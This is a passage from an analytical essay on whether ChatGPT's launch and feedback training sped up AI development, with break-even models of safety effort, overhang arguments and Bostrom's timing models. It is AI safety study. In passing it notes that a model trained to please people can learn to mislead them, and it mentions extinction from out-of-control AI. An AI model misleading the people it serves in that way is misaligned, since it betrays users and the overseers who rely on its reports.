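The guess of 3–7 years comes closest to answering that larger question. The participant who offered it thought that few organisations could have made OpenAI's bets, and that even fewer would have chosen to. They also thought that after one such system appeared, something as good as GPT-4 would have followed within three years, because larger models would then have been an obvious thing to try.

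How much this delay would have postponed powerful AI depends on what limits progress. In the first of the participant's two simplified worlds, only the price of computing matters, so powerful AI would not have been postponed at all. OpenAI's capabilities work is purely beneficial in that world, because it makes weaker systems appear earlier and gives researchers something to study.

In the second scenario, where progress is a series of discoveries, the full speedup would have carried through to later progress. Some of these discoveries are ideas, such as the transformer or feedback training. Others are demonstrations that a larger model works, which also persuade other companies to join in.

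In reality, a developer can make up for a weaker method with more computing power, or for less computing power with a better method. If this halved the delay, OpenAI's bets would have brought powerful AI forward by one and a half to three and a half years, at least 20 times Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT. The two figures are compatible because they concern different decisions.

Google's record is consistent with either a short delay or a long one if OpenAI had not existed. The same participant noted that PaLM, a Google model, had probably been the most powerful language model in the world for a time, and that Google had not released it. This suggests a short delay, because Google was able to build such systems. But Google built PaLM after GPT-3 had shown that very large models were worth building, and without OpenAI it might not have tried so soon. Another forum commenter suggested that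 DeepMind might have made the discovery instead. DeepMind had far more resources than OpenAI, so it could have gone from the first convincing demonstration to a dangerous system more quickly.

Feedback training accounts for only part of the 3–7 years, probably the smaller part. GPT-3 was developed without it, and the original transformer came from language researchers at Google with no connection to AI safety. Christiano thought the best argument against researchers like him was that people motivated by safety had helped train large language models at all. That criticism is more serious than the one about feedback training, and his estimate of a few days covers only his own contribution, not that of everyone at OpenAI who shared his motives.

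### The record since 2022

One part of Christiano's calculation now looks too cautious. He gave separate figures for a lasting rise in investment and for a rise in a single year, and the boom lasted. The $10 billion that he first called unreasonable looks small compared with later sums. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in March 2026 implies that the company was worth about $500 billion. OpenAI has forecast research spending of $183 billion for 2028, whereas venture capitalists put $155 billion into business software worldwide in 2024.

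But large sums do not prove a large counterfactual effect. In most counterfactual scenarios, GPT-4 would still have appeared by March 2023, and investors might have reacted to it in the same way. For example, Microsoft's $10 billion investment came within months of ChatGPT's launch, but GPT-4 already existed by then, and Microsoft was OpenAI's closest partner. Christiano counted GPT-4, DALL-E and the programming model Codex among the major reasons for OpenAI's valuation.

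Measures of capability are even harder to use. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every six months, an acceleration of four weeks would make the tasks about 11% longer at any given date, and one of 16 weeks would make them about 53% longer. Models come out at irregular intervals and vary in how well they suit the test, so nobody could detect the smaller effect in the data. An acceleration of several years would be large enough to detect, but only by comparison with a record of a world without OpenAI, which doesn't exist.

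A change in the rate of progress would be more informative than its level. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in a single index, and the best models' scores on it began to rise faster around April 2024. That was 17 months after ChatGPT's launch, about the delay one would expect if companies first had to raise money, build data centres and train models in them. The timing is consistent with the critics' proposed chain of causes.

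Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, offer a competing explanation. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, but usually with rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether a math answer is correct. They improve the models by spending more computing on training and by letting them think longer when someone uses them. One analyst argues that growth in the computing used for pretraining had meanwhile stalled, and that this shift lengthens timelines compared with what people expected from ever larger models.

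Reasoning models probably explain more of the later speed-up than ChatGPT's popularity does, because a new method can change the rate of progress more directly than money can. But the index had already begun to rise faster some months before o1, so they may not explain all of it. The two causes also overlap, because revenue from chat assistants helped pay for the large amounts of computing needed to train reasoning models by trial and error and to run them while they think for a long time.

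Feedback training may also have shortened timelines in a way that Christiano and Habryka left out of their 2023 calculations. It was an early large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models. Irving's team had to build substantial software for this from 2018, and OpenAI's staff gained years of practice before anyone trained a reasoning model. If that experience made o1 possible a few months sooner, the technical effect could be larger than the commercial one, and an estimate based only on ChatGPT's popularity would leave it out. Christiano would presumably reply that a specialist like Schulman would have applied reinforcement learning to language models anyway, and it is hard to say whether that is right.

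### Whether a delay would have led to faster change later

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that even if the critics were right that feedback training had sped up AI, avoiding it would not have saved all of that time. Avoiding it would have created an overhang, with progress slower at first and then faster once people realised that they had underestimated AI. He expected the catch-up to "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay. For example, if holding back ChatGPT delayed progress by four weeks at first, and companies later made up three of them by investing faster, the lasting delay would be one week.

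Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. A company that has been spending little on training can increase its spending tenfold in a year more easily than one that already pays for very large training runs. He therefore preferred that the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. He also believed that most useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind, so he put a low value on extra time in the early years. The value of lost time depends heavily on whether that is true. Making AI less useful in order to delay it reminded him of an anti-tax campaigner who lobbies to keep the tax code painful so that the public will turn against taxation.

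A commenter on Critch's post made a version of the argument based on computing. Computing gets cheaper every year, so if somebody had invented the equivalent of ChatGPT later, developers could have scaled it up faster. This argument assumes the first of the two simplified worlds, and it holds only to the extent that computing limits progress. If ideas are the limit, a delay builds up no unused capability to exploit, so it does gain time.

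Others doubted that the public's ignorance was much of a problem. Safety researchers did not need ChatGPT to learn what language models could do, because OpenAI already sold access to similar models and researchers were doing good work on them. Keeping everyone else unaware for longer would have given these researchers more time, and one commenter thought the launch did not change their work much. Christiano's best answer is that investors would have found out eventually and that the delay would have made their reaction sharper.

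A second objection is that catching up is a choice. A commenter asked whether it would be better to hold back and then collectively decide not to rush. Governments could have used a quieter period to prepare rules limiting how fast spending grows, but ministers and voters who underestimate AI are unlikely to support such rules. So critics who want a slowdown enforced by law have some reason to want the public to know what AI can do.

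The overhang argument also fits badly with Christiano's view that feedback training made little commercial difference. If developers could have built nearly the same product by imitation, avoiding feedback training would not have kept people ignorant of AI's abilities for long, and no large overhang would have formed. Christiano can argue in defence that avoiding it would have gained little time, or that it would have gained more time but lost most of it to the overhang. To use the second defence, he has to give up the claim that the technique hardly mattered.

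The sudden reaction to ChatGPT, months after OpenAI had finished the underlying model, is evidence that overhangs occur. OpenAI's release policy was meant to prevent abrupt change but still caused a good deal of it, although a longer wait might have caused more. If chat assistants had arrived later, AI development would probably not have fully caught up afterwards, because it takes years to build chip factories and power stations and to train experienced researchers.

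### The contribution of AI feedback

AI feedback could have saved only a little time in 2022 and 2023. Human ratings were not the main expense of building a model, and replacing some of them with a model's judgements did not reduce the cost of pretraining.

Christiano recalled that he and others had already discussed the idea while developing feedback training at OpenAI. They expected models to one day predict human judgements well enough for developers to stop collecting new ones. Any laboratory with a strong enough model could have tried this, so Anthropic's work probably brought the method forward by months at most.

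AI feedback may do more to increase the number of developers than to speed up the leading ones. A new company can build a competent assistant more easily if it uses an existing model as its judge instead of recruiting and supervising a large group of raters. This would add to the crowding that worried Habryka. The later gains from reasoning models owe less to AI feedback, since a program can check a mathematical answer without a person's or a model's opinion.

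## Whether more attention and money can make up for lost time

Lost time, government institutes and grants have no common unit. Critics of chat assistants usually measure the harm in time, so if a product brings powerful AI a week closer, they count one less week for safety researchers. This treats all weeks as equal, although far more people were working on AI safety in 2025 than in 2022. Counting the safety work done is fairer, and it also includes the effects of money and public attention, because money pays for researchers and attention attracts them.

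In early 2023, OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. If powerful AI requires a fixed amount of capability progress, a higher ratio means that researchers finish more safety work before it arrives, so in practice this measure agrees with the previous one.

Most people in this debate ultimately care about the chance of a catastrophe. But nobody can reliably estimate how much a grant or a law changes that chance, and even the starting estimates differ widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a survey in which experts on average gave human-level AI an 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, another in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% this century. The amount of useful safety work is a more practical measure, though people disagree about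 when such work became possible.

### When useful work could begin

In the discussion of Critch's post, one participant argued that OpenAI's bet on language models had taken almost no useful time from safety researchers, because most of their work before such models existed was a dead end. Another participant restated this by distinguishing the timeline, which people usually count from when somebody notices the problem, from preparation time, which starts only when researchers can make real technical progress on it. Language models may have brought the end of both periods closer, but they also made preparation time start earlier.

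The first participant gave several reasons for dismissing the earlier work. Much of it assumed that an advanced AI would resemble a computer program more than a human mind and would pursue a goal single-mindedly. One well-known thought experiment described an "Outcome Pump", a machine that brings about whatever its user specifies and can satisfy the literal request in a terrible way. The participant thought a machine driven by a language model would probably do what the user meant. Language models also gave researchers their first experimental evidence about anything like a general intelligence. Previously, they had relied on theory alone.

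An opponent of pausing AI development made a harsher version of this argument, saying that before GPT-3 in 2020, AI safety researchers had no general AI system to study. They therefore spent their time on theory, philosophical debate and toy experiments, according to this writer, who added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, had since admitted that its efforts failed.

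The argument has the same structure as the one about warning time. Let *p* be the time by which language models brought forward the start of useful work, and *a* the acceleration they caused:

change in preparation time = p − a

If language models let useful work begin five years earlier and brought powerful AI forward by three years, researchers gained two years. But the participant who separated the two periods guessed that language models would always have appeared a roughly fixed time before powerful AI, because they are impressive and practical enough to drive its development. In that case *p* equals *a*, and researchers neither gained nor lost time. They gained time only if something else, such as the price of computing, was holding powerful AI back.

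The argument is also a much stronger defense of training early language models such as GPT-3 than of launching ChatGPT. Researchers were already working on GPT-3 and its successors before November 2022, so *p* is close to zero for the launch alone.

Feedback training falls somewhere in between. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that researchers had to build the basic method before they could study how it fails. A model trained to please people can learn to mislead them, which gives researchers a realistic example of a failure they previously had to imagine. He also expected more ambitious methods, such as debate, to reuse the same techniques. In debate, AI systems argue for different answers so that a person can judge them more easily. If he is right, feedback training let researchers do some useful work earlier, whether or not ChatGPT succeeded.

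Feedback training grew out of work that predated large language models, so the claim that earlier research was worthless is too strong. A safety researcher who commented on a draft of OpenAI's plans in early 2023 thought that if capabilities stopped improving that day, there would still be many years of work left, particularly on understanding what happens inside existing models. On this view, the field already had enough to study but was short of time and people.

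Critics can also use the preparation-time argument to support the opposite conclusion. If safety work becomes more useful as AI becomes more capable, the last months before powerful AI are the most valuable for that work, and faster development may take those months away.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model illustrates how much extra work would make up for lost time. It uses invented round numbers and is not based on any published estimate of ChatGPT's effects.

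Suppose that ten years remained at ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so that powerful AI would arrive in late 2032. This is within the range of serious guesses. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives 2038 as his own median for AI that transforms the world, and reports 2030 as the median of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. Suppose also that safety effort adds up, so that what matters is the total by the time powerful AI arrives. The increase needed in the remaining time is then

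(total effort without the loss ÷ effort left after the loss) − 1

If people do 1 unit of work a year for ten years, the total is 10. If they lose the final year, they would have to do 11% more work in each of the other nine years to reach the same total (10 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.11).

If effort grows by 50% a year, people do 1 unit of work in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 38.4 in the tenth, for a total of 113.3 over the ten years. Losing the final year removes about a third of that total and leaves 74.9, so the other nine years would need 51% more effort to make up for it (113.3 ÷ 74.9 = 1.51). For comparison, the number of full-time workers grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, and funding has recently grown by more than 50% a year.

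Four weeks are a thirteenth of a year, so losing the last four removes 0.08 units in the constant case and 3.0 in the growing one. Losing the last three years leaves 7 of the 10 units in the constant case, but only 32.2 of the 113.3 in the growing one. The table also includes 16 weeks, the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT.

| Time lost from the end | Extra effort needed if effort is constant | Extra effort needed if effort grows 50% a year |
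|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 16 weeks | 3.2% | 12% |
| 1 year | 11% | 51% |
| 3 years | 43% | 252% |

The answer depends largely on how much chat assistants sped up AI development. Christiano's highest estimate was that the release of ChatGPT sped it up by four weeks. If that is right, an increase in safety effort of less than 3% would make up for the lost time, and a single well-funded institute might be enough to provide it. If the world lost three years, safety effort would need to be up to three and a half times what it would otherwise have been, starting in the first year. The evidence on public concern, institutes and funding could support an increase of a few percent, perhaps much more, but it comes nowhere near showing that chat assistants more than tripled safety effort.

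A much shorter timeline would increase the extra effort needed more than a delay in the gains would. If the gains begin only in the fifth year, making up for a lost final year takes 20% more effort in the constant case and 58% more in the growing one. Ord's 80% range for the timeline runs from 3 to 100 years. If only three years remained at the start, making up for the loss of the last would take 50% more effort over the other two years in the constant case and 90% more in the growing one.

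### Which year is lost

The growing case assumes that the amount of work people do each year depends on how many years have passed, and this assumption matters as much as the length of the acceleration. Under it, bringing powerful AI forward removes the tenth year, when people would have done the most work (38.4 units).

But safety effort may depend on how advanced AI is. If donors and new researchers respond to each more capable model, an event that brings the models forward by a year brings the response forward too. The lost year is then an early one, when little safety work is done, and the final year, when much more is done, still happens. Making up for that loss takes 0.9% more effort instead of 51%, and making up for three such years takes 4.4% instead of 252%.

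Christiano wrote that bringing "a ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week "is not a major cost", partly because few people in 2018 were doing much to reduce the risk, so losing a week then meant losing little work. His critics imagine losing a week at the end, when far more people will be working on systems that are far more relevant. Both descriptions of the same acceleration can be correct, because the two sides disagree about what makes safety effort grow.

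Funding seems to follow capability to a large extent. Coefficient Giving, for example, expanded mainly because of the pace of AI progress. This makes the lost time less harmful, but it also shrinks the benefit that can be credited to ChatGPT, since the money would have arrived at the same level of AI capability without it. Other kinds of preparation depend more on how many years are available. *Broad Timelines*, by Ord, lists work that produces results only after several years, including a doctorate, a book, a new research field and a career in government. A student can't finish a doctorate sooner because companies are training stronger models sooner. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

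The true cost of a lost year is therefore probably somewhere between the two extremes.

### What the calculation leaves out

Adding up effort assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If a year's progress rises with the square root of effort, doubling the effort yields only about 41% more progress. In the constant case, the increase in effort needed to make up for a lost final year then rises from 11% to 23%, and the increase for four lost weeks from 0.8% to 1.6%. Diminishing returns make large losses hard to make up, but a small loss still requires only a small increase in effort.

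Some research also has to happen in sequence. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where workers must finish one storey before starting the next. Money can pay for more workers on each storey, but they still have to build the storeys in order. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others he discussed, and noted that business examples usually involve delays of a couple of years at most. If alignment research resembles those examples, losing four weeks should rarely keep researchers from completing the sequence, but losing three years might.

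Ord's other considerations explain why the timing of a gain can matter more than its size. He thought that people who work directly on a distant danger often waste their effort because they cannot yet see which problem will matter, a limitation he called nearsightedness. Specific research done early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Some other work is worth more if done early, such as changing a mistaken course, improving an organisation, or recruiting people who will recruit others. An hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

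This helps the defenders of chat assistants. Ord recommended building up general resources first, and public attention, political influence and money are all resources that people can redirect once they understand the problem better. Such a gain in 2023 could be worth much more than the same number of extra working hours in 2031. But Ord warned that rapid growth can dilute a movement, change its values or make it more likely to collapse. He also argued for doing direct research late, which gives critics another reason to fear losing the final years.

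Attention may also run out if the public comes to see the warnings as a false alarm. Ord raises this possibility in *Broad Timelines* and advises people who work on AI risk not to say things now that would discredit them if powerful AI takes longer than expected. In the model, an increase in effort lasts until the end.

Laws and institutions fit the model even less well, because a half-finished law doesn't achieve half of what a finished one would. Small changes in timing usually have no effect on laws, but occasionally have a very large one. Suppose a country needs two years to pass an effective licensing law, and losing four weeks leaves it with only 23 months. It would lose everything the law would have achieved. But if the popularity of a chat assistant had persuaded the legislature to start three years earlier, losing four weeks would hardly matter.

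The break-even percentages also cover only the extra effort that chat assistants caused. If safety effort is 20% higher than expected, but half of that increase would have come anyway when GPT-4 appeared, chat assistants caused only 10 points of it. With 16 weeks lost, that correction turns a gain into a loss in the growing case, where the break-even point is 12%, but leaves a gain in the constant case, where it is 3.2%.

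Some safety efforts, such as feedback training and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, should count as both helping safety and speeding up AI development. One forum commenter estimated that perhaps 300 people were working on alignment and 30,000 on advancing AI. At those numbers, a researcher who contributes as much to each field as its average member adds about 0.3% to safety and 0.003% to capabilities, a ratio of 100 to 1. This supports Christiano's point that safety researchers are too few to do much accidental damage.

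His own case is less reassuring. He guessed that he had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, which is about a hundred times the average share among 30,000 people. That would cancel the whole advantage unless his contribution to safety was also far above average, as it may well have been.

Better safety techniques may even encourage people to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from advanced AI, rather than waiting, could be rational for humanity as a whole. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. If a better technique makes a reckless company confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back, the technique may not reduce the total risk.

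If AI had developed more slowly, safety researchers would have had more time. One forum writer pointed out that so would people developing other kinds of AI, some of which might be much harder to control than systems based on language models. If language models are relatively safe, their early lead was itself valuable. How valuable depends on whether they keep behaving in recognisably human ways as developers train them further, and the writer was not sure they would.

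### What a delay is worth

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of when to develop a dangerous technology. Their results differ mainly because they count different people and dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive and argues that stopping AI development would not be safe for them. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

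His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. However, the comparison is between launching now and never launching, and most critics of acceleration want neither.

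His later models let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting also has a drawback, since about 170,000 people die every day. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is at most a few years. It is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting achieves little.

About 170,000 people die each day, which amounts to almost 4.8 million deaths over four weeks, or about 0.06% of the world's population. Even if successful AI would have prevented all of them, a four-week delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. That is a small reduction if researchers are making good progress on a risk of 5% or 10%. Someone who counts only existing people therefore should not regard every week of delay as purely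 harmful.

Bostrom's most relevant model divides the time before wide deployment into two periods. Before anyone builds the decisive system, safety researchers make moderate progress because they can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their work. He expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it widely.

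If that is right, faster progress before powerful AI arrives may do little harm or even some good, provided that somebody can pause at the end. Bostrom thinks people may have more control over the pause than over the date of arrival, which depends largely on technical difficulty and competition. In his models, small changes in the length of the pause also matter more than equally small changes in the date.

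Apart from any weeks lost, chat assistants drew more companies into the race, and a developer with several close rivals will find it harder to stop. They also helped create the public alarm and the government testers that might one day make a pause possible, though by late 2026 those testers still had no power to impose one. Habryka and Christiano, who disagreed about much else, both suspected that the number of competitors mattered more than the date, and Bostrom's model gives a reason to think so.

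Bostrom lists many ways a pause can go wrong. People who pause too early may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse to try another. If research moves to countries or military programmes with less oversight, a pause could leave the most careless developers in front. And if computing and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers may advance abruptly once it ends.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, strongly disagrees with Bostrom's conclusions. In *Full speed ahead*, he counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader of the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, expected people to use its calculations to make acceleration sound desirable, even though they leave out almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that the paper's stance is meant as one part of a more complicated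 view, not as correct all things considered.

If future generations count, extinction destroys far more than the lives of people alive today. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if they reduce existential risk. By that standard, a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh the 4.8 million deaths that occur during a four-week delay.

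Delay can also be bad for future generations, because humanity may face other dangers while it waits. In a model that Bostrom attributes to Binder (2021), waiting is worthwhile only while safety improves faster, in percentage terms, than those other dangers accumulate. Bostrom summarises Aschenbrenner (2020) as arguing that faster economic growth can improve long-run survival even if it increases danger at first, because richer societies spend more on safety. By this kind of reasoning, some acceleration could be a benefit, but the reasoning would apply to chat assistants only if the money they earned led to proportionately more safety spending.

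### Where people come down, and why

Critch thinks OpenAI's products did more good than harm, and his position depends on how he thinks AI could cause extinction. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15–25%. He put the chance at about 50% for a slower process, in which many AI systems each obey their owners, but people gradually lose control of the economy and destroy themselves through pollution, exhausted resources and war. Alignment researchers can't prevent this second outcome by making each system obedient. Societies would have to agree on how to use AI, so in Critch's view, public understanding of the problem may help more than extra months of technical research.

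Another participant agreed and called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to the discussion of AI risk since LessWrong's founding essays. This person had found it plausible that the public would take the danger seriously only when it was too late to respond, and thought ChatGPT might have disproved this. The weak point in Critch's argument is that it needs the discussion to produce effective rules, and the response up to late 2026 consisted mostly of testing, reporting duties and voluntary promises.

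The participant who estimated that OpenAI had lost the world three to seven years came to the opposite conclusion. This person ranked OpenAI at about the 90th percentile of the companies that might have led AI development instead, but did not think its virtues were nearly enough to make up for that much time. The break-even figures make this conclusion hard to avoid if the lost years come from the end. But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the estimate, which covers all of OpenAI's early bets, so it counts much less against the launch of ChatGPT alone.

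Habryka thought ChatGPT had done harm by speeding up AI development, if only by two to four months, and by drawing less careful companies into the race. Someone who shares his view can accept that safety funding rose by 12%, enough to make up for 16 weeks in the growing case, and still think the world is worse off because more organisations could now make a fatal mistake. Another participant accepted that ChatGPT had increased awareness of the risk, but judged it harmful overall because most of the investment it attracted went into making AI more capable.

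Christiano's position is closest to neutral, at least on the commercial effects. He thought that the acceleration was small, that faster progress later would have cancelled much of any delay, and that early weeks contained little valuable work. He was defending his research rather than the product launch, and in the comments on his post he said it was reasonable to think that releasing ChatGPT had been "a really destructive decision". The preparation-time argument also leads to a neutral verdict for people who believe that language models would always have come a fixed number of years before powerful AI, because then no one has gained or lost time to prepare.

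Hardly anyone in these discussions argued outright that the answer is unknowable, but several came close. The reader who passed on the objection to Critch had wavered for a month, thinking that the releases had probably brought powerful AI closer but that a more gradual series of products might never have alarmed anyone. Someone who remains undecided for these reasons believes that effects nobody can measure, such as the effect on a future company's willingness to pause, may be larger than those people have tried to estimate.

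In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people who do not know when powerful AI will arrive should not pick the date they prefer, just as a mayor told of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year should not plan as if it won't. The same reasoning applies to how much ChatGPT sped up AI development. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it did so by two weeks but gives a 10% chance to three years. The average amount of lost time is then about 17 weeks, and nearly 16 of them come from the unlikely three-year case.
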